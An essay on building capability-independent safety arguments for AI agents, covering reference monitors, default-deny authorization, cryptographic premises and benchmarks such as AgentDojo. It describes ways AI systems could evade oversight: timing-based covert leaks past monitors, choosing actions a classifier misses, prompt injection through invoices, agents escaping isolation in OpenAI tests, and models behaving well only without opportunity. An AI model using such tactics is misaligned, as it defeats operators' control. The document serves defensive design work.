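# Safety arguments that hold without any estimate of model capability

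## Safety cases and where capability estimates enter them

A safety argument for an AI system gives reasons to think the system will not do serious harm where people use it. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay suppliers from its bank account. The managers might argue that the agent will not empty the account because it is unable to plan a theft, or that it cannot empty the account because the bank refuses any payment above $500. To check the first argument, someone has to find out what the model inside the agent can do, and repeat the work whenever the vendor ships a new model. The second argument relies on the bank's limit, which someone can check without testing the model.

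The bank argument has a flaw as worded. Twenty payments of $500 would empty an account that holds $10,000, so the company also needs a cap on the total. An auditor could spot this without knowing anything about AI. Any flaw in the theft argument, however, would depend on the model's capability, meaning what the model can do when it tries, whether or not anyone has measured it.

An AI agent is a model that requests actions through tools. A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, ordinary software reads that text, recognises a request, such as a payment of $310 to a named supplier, and passes it to a program that can carry it out. The result goes back to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counted a system as an agent only if, among other things, it could make at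 least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools, and write to a computer as well as read from it. A company can place a limit at the step where software turns text into an action, without changing the model.

### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Offshore oil and the railways followed after their own disasters in the late 1980s. Regulators moved from checking compliance with fixed rules to setting goals, and left operators to show how they met those goals.

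A safety case consists of a top-level claim, evidence, an argument that connects the two, and a description of the operating context in which the claim holds. For the payments agent, the claim might be that it cannot cost the company more than $5,000 in a day. The argument would be that every payment goes through one bank, which refuses further payments once the day's total reaches that figure. The evidence might be the bank's written terms and the record of a trial in which staff tried to exceed the limit. The context is this account at this bank. If somebody later gives the agent a company credit card, the case no longer holds, even though the model and the bank have not changed.

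In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress that the developer carries the burden of proof, so reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe. They also insist that the claim be about outcomes. The developer has to explain why the test results mean that the risk is acceptable, not just show that it ran the best available tests. In their illustrative sketch, a risk is unacceptable if it has a one in ten million or higher chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

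None of this guarantees a good argument. Habli and colleagues concede that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool, and the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 pointed out that preparing one can become a paperwork exercise. But a safety case does require people to write down their premises, so that others can object to them.

In safety cases for AI, the premise about the model attracts the most objections. An aircraft maker knows what each part should do because an engineer specified it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers of large models find out what the models can do after training. Those capabilities can change with a new prompt, further training or different software around the model. Work on safety cases for the most advanced models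 has nonetheless centred on capability, and Habli and colleagues observe that it has mostly examined capability apart from any particular deployment.

### Four arguments and what each assumes about the model

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference to AI advisers. Much of the field still uses some version of this scheme. The paper explains it with an analogy in which a robber stands for the AI system and a diamond for the catastrophe.

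In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. The argument that an agent is unable to plan a theft is one example. To support such a claim, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) lists the strategies by which the model, or somebody using it, could cause the harm. Testing most of these directly would be reckless, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that a model should be able to do if it could carry out the real strategy. For the worry that a model might earn money online and copy itself from server to server, one proxy task is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The developers then train the model further on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks, and if it still fails, they conclude that it lacks the dangerous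 ability.

That conclusion depends on three assumptions. The extra training must bring out whatever ability the model has. The model must not gain the ability later, from experience in use or from better software around it. And the red team must be roughly as inventive as the model and its users, which is hard to check because the red team cannot list the strategies it failed to think of. Developers can leave a margin, for instance by showing that the model fails at much easier versions of the task. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, after which the developer must write a new case. Even with a margin, the whole argument is an upper bound on model capability. Clymer and colleagues rate its evidence as potentially strong but doubt that it will work for powerful systems, since a system able to automate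 half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

A control argument claims that safeguards such as input and output filters, monitoring and a sealed environment prevent the system from causing harm it might otherwise cause. This claim usually still depends on an estimate of the model's capability. In the standard version, set out by Clymer and colleagues, one premise is that the safeguards restrict the system, and another is that neither the users nor the system can evade them. The second premise is supported in the same way as an inability argument, with proxy tasks, extra training and a red team. Clymer and colleagues write that control "depends on capability evaluations". A control argument does not rely on the model's good behaviour, because the developer assumes that untrustworthy models will pursue the best harmful strategy open to them.

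Their method for putting a number on the risk shows where the capability estimate sits. Developers build a mock environment, have the system attempt the harm there, and count how often an attempt succeeds and how often the safeguards catch it. Suppose that in real use the developer would withdraw every system at the first catch. If attempts are independent of each other, the probability that one succeeds before any is caught is

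P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

If one attempt in every hundred succeeds, 49 are caught and the other fifty come to nothing, the chance that the system succeeds before it is caught is 1/50, or 2%. Clymer and colleagues note that attempts are not independent, because a system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the safeguards, and they suggest giving it practice attempts before the count begins to allow for this. But even a perfect count applies only to one model facing one set of safeguards. A stronger model will have different odds, which can't be worked out from the 2%.

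A trustworthiness argument claims that a system would not cause harm even if it could. The developer tests the system's behaviour widely, finds it consistent with some property, such as following the developer's rules, and argues that it will stay that way in use. This outline includes no upper bound on capability, but one tends to enter at the hardest step, which is ruling out that the model behaves well only while it has no good opportunity to do otherwise. Two of the ways Clymer and colleagues suggest of ruling this out are inability arguments on a smaller scale. One is that the model lacks the abilities it would need for such a pretence, such as enough knowledge of its own situation. The other is that it cannot do the necessary reasoning without revealing it in its written-out thoughts.

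In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers that judge another system to be safe. The developer must show that the advisers are at least as competent as the human decision-makers they replace, and that they give their honest best judgement. The competence premise also requires a capability estimate, but only a lower bound, which is easier to establish than an upper bound because an adviser demonstrates its ability by answering many hard questions well. Clymer and colleagues expect competence to be easy to verify. The honesty premise needs a trustworthiness argument, and so depends on any inability claims that argument uses.

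A safety case that relies on behavioural tests alone for an upper bound on a model's capability has to assume that the model cooperates with the tests, as Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Evaluators report that upper bounds are getting harder to establish, among them Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, from METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. Meanwhile, companies have given agents write access to computers, and only four of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined came with safety evaluations specific to the agent.

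The bank's limit is a safeguard, so it falls under control in this scheme, but the premise about evasion has a different kind of support. The company shows that the bank refuses a $600 payment no matter who or what requests it, rather than testing how often the model can get $600 out. This is a capability-independent claim, one that stays true for every possible sequence of model outputs, given stated premises about things other than the model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a claim of this type for the software around a simple agent and compares it to reactor control rods that fall by gravity when active control is lost.

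### The model as an untrusted component

Computer security has dealt with untrusted programs for decades and has established terms for the parts of the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego, Nvidia and elsewhere, applies those terms to AI agents.

The action boundary consists of all the interfaces through which the agent can reach anything worth protecting, such as files, commands, the network and any stored data that outlasts the session. The model, on one side of this boundary, reads the user's task and whatever it meets along the way, and requests actions. A reference monitor at the boundary, outside the model, checks every requested action against a policy before it happens, and permits or refuses it. An authorised person writes the policy, and nothing the agent reads on a web page can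 widen it. The trusted base is the hardware, software and people that must work correctly for the limit to hold. In the payments example, the reference monitor is the bank's check on each payment, and the trusted base includes the bank's computers, the rule as the bank recorded it, and any employee who can raise the limit over the phone.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumptions about how the model will behave. The policy has to hold whether the model is sound, badly trained, or targeted by an attacker who has planted instructions in an invoice. The paper's standard is that the security argument "should hold across models within the stated boundary". A forbidden action that the monitor stops does not count as a breach, however often the model requests it. The paper also treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted base itself, so any part of the monitor that the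 model can reach must withstand any request, just as an operating system must withstand any input from a hostile program.

The kind of safety argument a rule supports depends on where the rule is enforced. If the company writes the $500 rule into the agent's instructions, the rule is text that the model reads, and the safety argument is a trustworthiness argument. If a script on the company's own server enforces the rule, but the agent has permission to edit files on that server, the company needs the premise that the model will not manage to change the script, which makes this an inability argument. The company can defend the limit without discussing the model only if the check runs somewhere the agent cannot alter and no payment can bypass it. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by arguing that the text the model reads does not contain what a user has authorised,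 that training therefore cannot supply it, and that the check belongs where requested actions can be compared with a known authority.

The monitor enforces the policy somebody wrote, which may not capture what people wanted. For example, a bank that refuses payments above $500 will still pay a forged invoice for $480. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this gap between policy and intent as an open research problem. Harms that depend on meaning, such as a misleading report, may never involve a forbidden action at the boundary.

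Some critics have a more basic worry that a capable enough model will find a weakness in whatever confines it. They can point to an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The position paper replies that the isolation there was incomplete, so the incident does not show that isolation fails when engineers build it properly. This is fair, but the gap was diagnosed after the event, and a safety case has to justify relying on the boundary beforehand. A developer can argue that the monitor has no flaw that a request could exploit, which is a claim about the monitor that engineers can try to establish by keeping it small and checking it. A developer who argues instead that the monitor may have flaws but this model will not find them is relying on an estimate of model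 capability, and is therefore making an inability argument about the bank's software.

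## When a claim holds for any model

A capability-independent claim has three parts: premises A about the trusted base and the world, a limit H on the harm, and the words "for every". Write σ for a sequence of outputs that a model could send, and harm(σ) for the worst damage that can follow from it while the premises are true. The claim is then:

if A is true, harm(σ) ≤ H for every σ.

The developer has to fix A and H before anyone picks σ. If H could depend on σ, the claim would be empty, since every sequence does some finite amount of damage. A also can't include assumptions about the model, even ones that seem harmless. For example, assuming that "the agent rarely requests more than ten payments a day" would exclude sequences that the claim has to cover.

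For the payments agent, A might be that money can leave only through one account, that the bank's computers apply the $5,000 daily cap as recorded, and that nobody raises the cap. H is $5,000 a day. The possible output sequences include legitimate requests, forged invoices, ten thousand requests in a minute and pages of random characters, and in each case the bank stops paying once the day's total reaches the cap. Models that learn from refusals need no separate treatment, because whatever strategy an agent follows, the outputs it sends are one of the possible sequences.

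### The replacement test

To check such a claim quickly, we can replace the model with an opponent who wants to do as much damage as possible, knows the whole design, has unlimited time and computing power, and sends the worst possible outputs. If the harm still stays at or below H, the claim holds for every model. A $500 rule written only in the agent's instructions fails this test, and so does a limit on single payments with no cap on the total. With the daily cap, the opponent can get at most $5,000.

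The opponent can send only what the model could have sent, through the same channel, so it cannot, for example, go to the bank in person. It also doesn't know any secret that the system has kept from it. Suppose that a payment above the cap needs a six-digit code. One of the possible output sequences contains the right code, so a claim about every sequence fails for anything that a secret protects. The developer can repair the claim by making it about probability. If a machine draws the code at random, nothing about the code leaks, and the bank locks the account after three wrong guesses, then any opponent, however capable, has at most a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of getting through.

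The test's drawback is that H describes the worst case, which may be far from anything a real agent would do. A company whose agent has paid only legitimate invoices for a year still has to record a possible loss of $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year if nobody notices. If the company can't afford that loss, it has to lower the cap or add an argument about the model.

Vendors often support a safeguard with evidence that sounds similar but is much weaker. A safeguard that worked with all twelve models in a trial may fail with a thirteenth. One that held for a month against a skilled red team is better supported, but the test covers only what that team could find in a month. A claim that a safeguard is unlikely to fail may or may not hold for every model, depending on where the chance of failure comes from. If faulty memory chips make the bank apply the wrong cap one day in a million,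 and nothing the agent sends affects the chips, the figure is the same for every model. If the figure is the share of attacks that got through in a trial, it applies only to the attackers in that trial.

### What a monitor can enforce on an arbitrary program

A reference monitor has to enforce its policy on a program without any information about that program. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which policies can be enforced this way by monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break the policy. These monitors include firewalls and most of the protection built into operating systems.

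Such a monitor can observe only what the program has done so far in the current run, which restricts the policies it can enforce in three ways. The policy must apply to each run separately, because the monitor can't observe the other runs the program might have produced. Once a run violates the policy, nothing later in the run can undo the violation, because the program might stop before then. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, because the monitor can't wait forever. Computer scientists call a policy that meets all three conditions a safety property. The term is narrower than the everyday word "safety" and covers rules of the form "this never happens".

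One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to track whether the program has read a file. It permits everything until that happens, and everything except sending afterwards. An agent that opens the payroll file and then tries to send an email is blocked, whether or not it meant to leak the salaries. The daily cap works in the same way, but the monitor tracks a running total and permits a payment p only if total + p ≤ $5,000.

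A monitor of this type cannot ensure that something good eventually happens. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make a seller who does nothing deliver it. Similarly, no monitor can guarantee that the payments agent pays its suppliers, because the opponent in the replacement test can stay silent. Adding a deadline doesn't help. "Paid within 30 days" is a safety property, since a violation is plain on day 31, but the monitor can't prevent that violation, because the deadline passes even if the agent is halted. The company could have a clerk pay any invoice still open on day 29, but the guarantee would then come from the clerk.

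Halting an agent is safe only in some settings. A company that halts its payments agent risks some late fees, but a hospital that halts an agent running a ventilator may kill the patient, so it needs a backup that works without the agent.

A monitor also cannot enforce rules that compare several possible runs, such as general secrecy. For example, an agent that knows whether two firms are about to merge could leak this by posting a weather report every morning, at 9:00 if the merger is on and at 9:05 if it is off. A monitor that sees a report at 9:00 has no reason to object, because the leak lies in the difference between this run and the one that would have happened if the merger had been off, which the monitor never sees. (Noninterference, the strict form of secrecy, is a condition on such pairs of runs.) The monitor can enforce a cruder rule that prevents the leak, such as no messages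 at all after the agent has read the merger file, but the company then loses the harmless messages too.

Another option is to change what the program receives. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) describes a folder that contains a secret file, and a policy that an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. No monitor can enforce this policy, but an administrator can rewrite the program so that every listing of the folder omits the file, leaving the program nothing to react to. Nobody knows how to rewrite a large AI model this precisely, but its operators can still keep a secret out of everything it reads.

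Schneider's theorem shows that monitors can enforce only safety properties. They cannot enforce all of these, and the payment deadline is one exception. Even when a property is enforceable, the monitor must be able to stop the program, see every relevant step, and be out of the program's reach. The policy must also match the real world. A ban on sending messages works only if somebody has listed every way to send one, and Schneider warned that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a coding agent that needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data out, but the developers had left one such command off the list. Monitors are easy to combine, though. Two running side by side enforce both policies, and an extra restriction never breaks a safety property that already holds.

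### The argument that containment is uncomputable

A well-known argument from computability theory seems to rule out any such guarantee for a sufficiently advanced AI. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no procedure can reliably contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the brightest humans.

Alfonseca and colleagues start from the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can always tell which will happen for a given program and input. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) could always tell correctly whether program R, run on input D, will harm humans. For any program T and input I, one can build a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I, isolated from the outside world, and then carries out HarmHumans(), an instruction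 that harms people. HaltHarm does harm if and only if T finishes, so applying Harm to HaltHarm would show whether T finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input, and they conclude that its containment is incomputable.

The proof is sound, but its scope is disputed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers work on particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers could likewise design an AI that people can check and that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. This is a good defence of research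 on safer AI designs, but it can't support a claim meant to hold for any model, because it applies only to models designed with these restrictions.

Hamlen and colleagues had published a more useful answer fifteen years before the argument appeared. Their example is the rule that a program must never write to the first 512 cells of a disk, which hold the code that starts the computer. Deciding in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever do this is as hard as the halting problem. A monitor can instead check each write as the program requests it, and block it if the cell is one of the 512. The same method works on HaltHarm. In the proof, HarmHumans() is one explicit instruction, so a monitor that blocks it makes HaltHarm harmless, even though nobody can predict whether T will finish and HaltHarm will reach that instruction.

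Alfonseca and colleagues also set a higher standard than a safety case requires. They call a machine containable only if the control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in all other cases. A developer can give up the second condition, and no theorem rules out a control strategy that blocks too much. The bank that refuses every payment above $500, for example, turns down many harmless ones.

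The argument still holds where nobody can list the harmful actions. A computer can apply the rule "no payment above $500" by comparing two numbers, but to apply "no message that leads anyone to hurt themselves", it would have to predict what readers will do, and no exact procedure for that exists. A claim that holds for any model therefore has to be about actions that a monitor can recognise when the model requests them. People have to argue separately that preventing those actions keeps the harm below H.

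### A classifier, an interlock and a cipher

A harm classifier is a model trained to label text or actions as harmful or harmless. It sits outside the agent, as a reference monitor does, but it fails the replacement test because if it labels even one harmful action harmless, the opponent sends that action first.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) gives figures for this kind of probabilistic protection. In a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. They succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when they had 100 attempts and could adapt. Those are good results, but they measure how well the model resists attackers, and the replacement test removes the model. Auto mode, a feature of the company's coding agent that automates some of the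 approvals users would otherwise give, catches about 83% of "overeager" actions before they happen, but an opponent would choose actions from the other 17%.

Anthropic accepts that any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss, so it also puts hard boundaries around its agents. A classifier is still worth having because it can bring the expected harm well below H, but it cannot support the claim that the harm never exceeds H.

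A mechanical interlock does much better. Suppose an AI agent runs a metal press with a safety door, and the wire that powers the motor passes through a switch that closes only when the door is shut. The claim is that the press never moves while the door is open, whatever the agent outputs. The premises are that the wiring is as drawn, that the switch does not stick, that nobody bridges it, and that nothing under the agent's control can reach it. If the agent also operates a robot arm next to the press, the last premise is false, and the claim then depends on what the model can work out how to do with the arm. If the builders replace the switch with a sensor that reports to the agent's own software, they lose the guarantee altogether. Even the best interlock prevents only the harm named in the claim, so the agent could still ruin every sheet of metal in the factory with the door shut.

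Most encryption fails the test, even though it seems mechanical. For example, suppose an agent has access to a company's encrypted messages but not the key. With most encryption, the claim that the agent learns nothing about what the messages say does not hold for every model.

With a one-time pad the claim is true for any model. The key is a string of random bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each bit of the message where the matching bit of the key is 1. Take a message of one bit, with 1 for "the merger is on" and 0 for "the merger is off", and toss a coin for the key. If the encrypted bit is 1, then either the message was 1 and the key 0, or the message was 0 and the key 1. The coin makes these equally likely, so the encrypted bit gives nothing away. For a message of n bits, exactly one key turns any given message m into the encrypted text c, and each key has probability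 1/2ⁿ. Every message is therefore equally likely to produce c, and it follows from Bayes' rule that

P(m | c) = P(m).

An opponent who sees the encrypted text learns only the message's length, so more intelligence or computing power would not help. Cryptographers call this unconditional security. It requires a truly random key that stays secret and is never reused. These requirements are premises about the trusted base.

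Few organisations use one-time pads, because a pad requires as much secret key as there is data to encrypt. Ordinary encryption protects messages of any length with one short key, which is 128 bits long in the widely used cipher AES-128. For a long message, usually only one key produces sensible text, so the encrypted text determines the message. An opponent with unlimited computing power could find it by trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. Only the amount of work this takes protects the message, and nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. This protection, called computational security, relies on an inability argument about mathematics, because it assumes that no attacker, including the model, can find a fast enough method.

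### How safe is a premise about cryptography?

Until recently it was reasonable to ignore this point, since cryptographers had spent decades looking for shortcuts and AI models were no help. In July 2026 Anthropic published such a shortcut, an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. HAWK was a digital signature scheme and a candidate for a US standard. Signature schemes prove that a message comes from the holder of a secret key, and a monitor that acts only on signed approvals depends on one. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The attack in effect halves the length of the key. Finding it took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

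For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack code needs less than four hours on a 96-core server. The two versions meant for actual use are still impractical to attack, although their estimates also fell, from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, because the larger keys it now needed would have made it uncompetitive.

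Nobody had deployed HAWK, and a standards process exists to find flaws in candidates. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed a more serious problem in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers are not affected. The US National Security Agency had already urged operators of national security systems to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

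According to Anthropic and OpenAI, these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The attacks were therefore always among the possible outputs, and the only change was that a model could now find them. Anyone who relied on the affected methods to claim in a safety case that "nobody can forge this signature" was estimating capability, probably without noticing.

Some cryptographic premises are still reasonable. In the July work, Anthropic also reported an attack on a weakened form of AES-128 that uses seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it is infeasible because the attacker would need the encrypted versions of about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their own choosing, and the full cipher remains unbroken. A developer who relies on AES has far better support than one who relied on HAWK. But that support consists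 of failed attempts by people and models so far, and the models are improving quickly. By Anthropic's account, they went in one year from being unable to break the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. A safety case that uses computational security should list it as an assumption about capability and include a plan for replacing the method.

### Premises about the model, the trusted base and the world

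Cryptography is one example of how an assumption about the model can hide inside a premise about the trusted base or the world. A capability-independent claim cannot rely on a premise that is openly about the model, such as "the agent cannot plan a theft". The definition does allow premises about the trusted base, such as "the bank's software applies the cap as recorded", and premises about the world, such as "the company has no second account the agent could draw on".

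The premise about the bank's software implicitly relies on an estimate of model capability if its only support is that nobody has yet found a request that changes the cap, because a more capable searcher might find one. When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software the company pointed it at, including several major cryptographic libraries.

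A long record without a breach is some evidence that software is secure. Anthropic found that the established isolation software around its agents had been dependable, and that the part that failed was a filter the company had written itself. But even twenty years without a breach only shows that past attackers failed, and a more capable model may find a flaw they missed.

Premises about the world can also contain a hidden assumption about the model's capability. For example, "The bank's staff will not raise the cap because of an email" is a statement about people, but if the agent can email them, whether it is true may depend on how persuasive the model is.

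A developer can find these hidden assumptions by checking, for each premise, whether the opponent from the replacement test could make it false with any output. No output can change how a coin landed, or send current through an open switch that the agent can't reach. If a premise depends on a large program that nobody has fully checked, the developer doesn't know whether some output could make it false. A safety case that relies on the program anyway should include in its list of premises an estimate of the model's ability to find flaws in it.

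## Default-deny authorization

Under default-deny authorization, the reference monitor refuses every action that is not on a list of permitted actions. A bank's payment cap checks only payments, but most agents can do other things too. The payments agent might also read invoices, search a shared drive, send email and edit the supplier list. If the company listed forbidden actions instead, the opponent from the replacement test would pick a harmful one that nobody had thought to list.

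Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended default-deny authorization for computer systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which set out design principles that security engineers still use. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a program has no access to anything until someone grants it. They reasoned that designers make mistakes. Users soon complain if a legitimate action is missing from a list of permitted ones, but normal use may never reveal that a harmful action is missing from a list of forbidden ones. The principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access and to be wary of relying on an earlier approval. Least privilege means that each program gets only the rights its job requires.

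### How one payment gets permission

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that follows these principles. Suppose the payments agent tries to send $310 to a supplier called Norton Paper.

1. The agent outputs a request that names the action (send money), its arguments ($310, Norton Paper) and a purpose (pay a bill). No money has moved yet.
2. The monitor looks up the action in a policy that a person wrote beforehand. If the action is missing from the policy, the monitor refuses.
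3. The monitor checks the arguments, because a payment to a stranger is also an instance of "send money". It keeps a record of where values came from, and refuses a recipient whose name appears only in untrusted material, such as the text of an email. If the user named Norton Paper in the task, the recipient passes.
4. The monitor issues a permission token, an unforgeable credential that grants one specific right. In the example banking policy, a token is good for one payment within 30 seconds.
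5. A separate gateway checks that the token matches the request and is still valid, and only then forwards the request to the bank.
6. The monitor logs its decision, along with the reason for any refusal.

A token can tie an approval to one action. Security texts call such a token a "capability", a term unrelated to what a model can do. Many agents instead hold a password that works for a whole session, so anyone who misleads the agent can use everything the password gives access to.

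The monitor can also make further checks, such as requiring the agent to look up the account balance before paying. It keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and drops by 30% with every refused or abnormal action. After two such actions the agent can no longer change anything, and after three the monitor cuts it off. The score helps catch clumsy attacks, but it adds little to a claim about every model, since an opponent who makes only permitted requests keeps a good score. The stated purpose of a request also adds little, because the model supplies it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't treat it as evidence that the request is benign.

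### What the monitor guarantees

Write P for the set of permitted actions, including their permitted arguments, and executed(σ) for the actions that actually take place when the model sends the outputs σ. The claim is:

executed(σ) ⊆ P for every σ.

The claim is that no action outside the permitted set takes place, whatever the model outputs. It rests on three premises: every path from the agent to anything worth protecting goes through the monitor, the monitor applies the policy correctly, and the model cannot edit the policy. To establish a limit on harm, the developer needs a fourth premise, that the policy is correct, meaning that the worst anyone could do with the actions in P, in any order and combination, stays within H.

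The premise about the monitor is the easiest to support, because a monitor can be small. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a monitor whose rules can only compare numbers and check whether a value is on a list. The rules have no loops, so every check finishes, and the decision procedure is fifteen lines long. The monitor blocks an action if the agent's credential has expired, no policy covers the action, or the action breaks a rule. If the authorization service is down, the agent can't act.

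Uchibeke acknowledges that no proof about these fifteen lines can show that every action passes through them. The software around the agent has to call the monitor each time. If the agent can run its own code on the same machine, it may find a way to act without going through the monitor, so the first premise then depends on isolation.

Both of these monitors sign their permission tokens with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, so they are secure only if the model cannot forge a signature. As the attack on HAWK showed, this is an assumption about capability. A developer can avoid it by making each token a random 128-bit number and having the gateway accept only numbers on a list it shares with the monitor. If k tokens are valid, a guess succeeds with probability k/2¹²⁸, however capable the guesser is. As with the six-digit code, this holds only if the numbers are random and stay secret.

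### Can a right end up in the wrong hands?

Policies change routinely, as when managers add suppliers or one agent hands part of a job to another. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman asked whether anyone can tell in advance if such changes could ever give a right to someone who should not have it.

The rights in a system can be represented as a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists what that user or program may do to that object. The table can be changed only by a fixed set of commands. For example, a command might let A give B the right to read file F if A owns F, while other commands create new users and files. A right leaks if some sequence of commands adds it to a cell that didn't have it before.

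Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no procedure can determine, for every table and every set of commands, whether a given right can leak. Their proof uses the table to simulate a computer. The rows act as memory, the rights in them act as stored symbols, and each command carries out one step of a calculation. They choose the commands so that the given right appears only if the calculation finishes. A procedure that could always predict leaks would therefore solve the halting problem.

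The proof relies on commands that can add rows without limit and make several changes at once. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that the question has a computable answer if each command makes only one change, or if no command creates anything new. Even then, finding the answer can take impractically long. Letting no agent change the table is much easier, because the developer can then see who has a right by reading it.

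A company whose agents share work needs a slightly looser rule, and AGENTCAP lets agents delegate permissions but not expand them. When a supervising agent passes a token to a worker, the action and resource must stay the same, the number of uses and the time left cannot increase, and the number of further handovers allowed must decrease. Since no handover adds a right, a chain of handovers cannot add one either. For example, a worker that receives permission to pay Norton Paper once cannot turn it into permission to pay somebody else.

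These conditions apply to each token separately, so they don't by themselves prevent a supervisor with permission for one payment from passing it to three workers, who would then make three payments. The gateway also has to count uses across all tokens that descend from the same original.

### What current designs cost

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), which protects agents against prompt injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program containing every step. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts values such as the total on an invoice. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the sources of each value, and checks a policy before each tool call. The text of an invoice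 can change a value or decide which planned branch the program takes, but it cannot add a step.

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and hundreds of versions with planted attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while the SecureClaw monitor, which is less restrictive, completed 59 (61%). Without any protection, the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested completed 71% of the tasks on average, and the best completed 89%. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differed, but the loss in completed tasks is clearly large.

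Much of CaMeL's loss in completed tasks comes from its policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) ran CaMeL on the 21 Slack tasks with its policies on and off. With Claude Opus 4.7, CaMeL completed 15 tasks without policies and 5 with them, and with GPT-5.4 it completed 17 and 5. The policies also provide much of the protection. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) repeated the experiment with another model, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the policies off, and none succeeded with them on.

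Planning everything in advance causes another part of the loss. The planner must write the whole program before seeing any of the data, and *MetaPermit* (2026) found runs in which the program worked but left out a necessary step. Stronger models handle this better. On a second benchmark, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 points for the two strongest.

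CaMeL's separation of planning from reading protects against outsiders who plant text, but it fails the replacement test because it assumes that the planner works for the user. If the opponent takes the planner's place, the program will contain whatever steps the opponent wants, and only the policies will restrict what the program does. The separation can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that text which one agent treats as data can reach the next agent as an instruction, even though CaMeL protects both. They fixed this by adding a separate channel for data between agents, after which no attack in their tests succeeded.

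AGENTCAP treats every request as untrusted, and its measured loss in task completion is smaller. With GPT-4o, the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo fell from 45.6% to 5.1%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 81.4% to 78.4%. With GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell from 33.2% to zero, and task completion fell by 7.2 percentage points.

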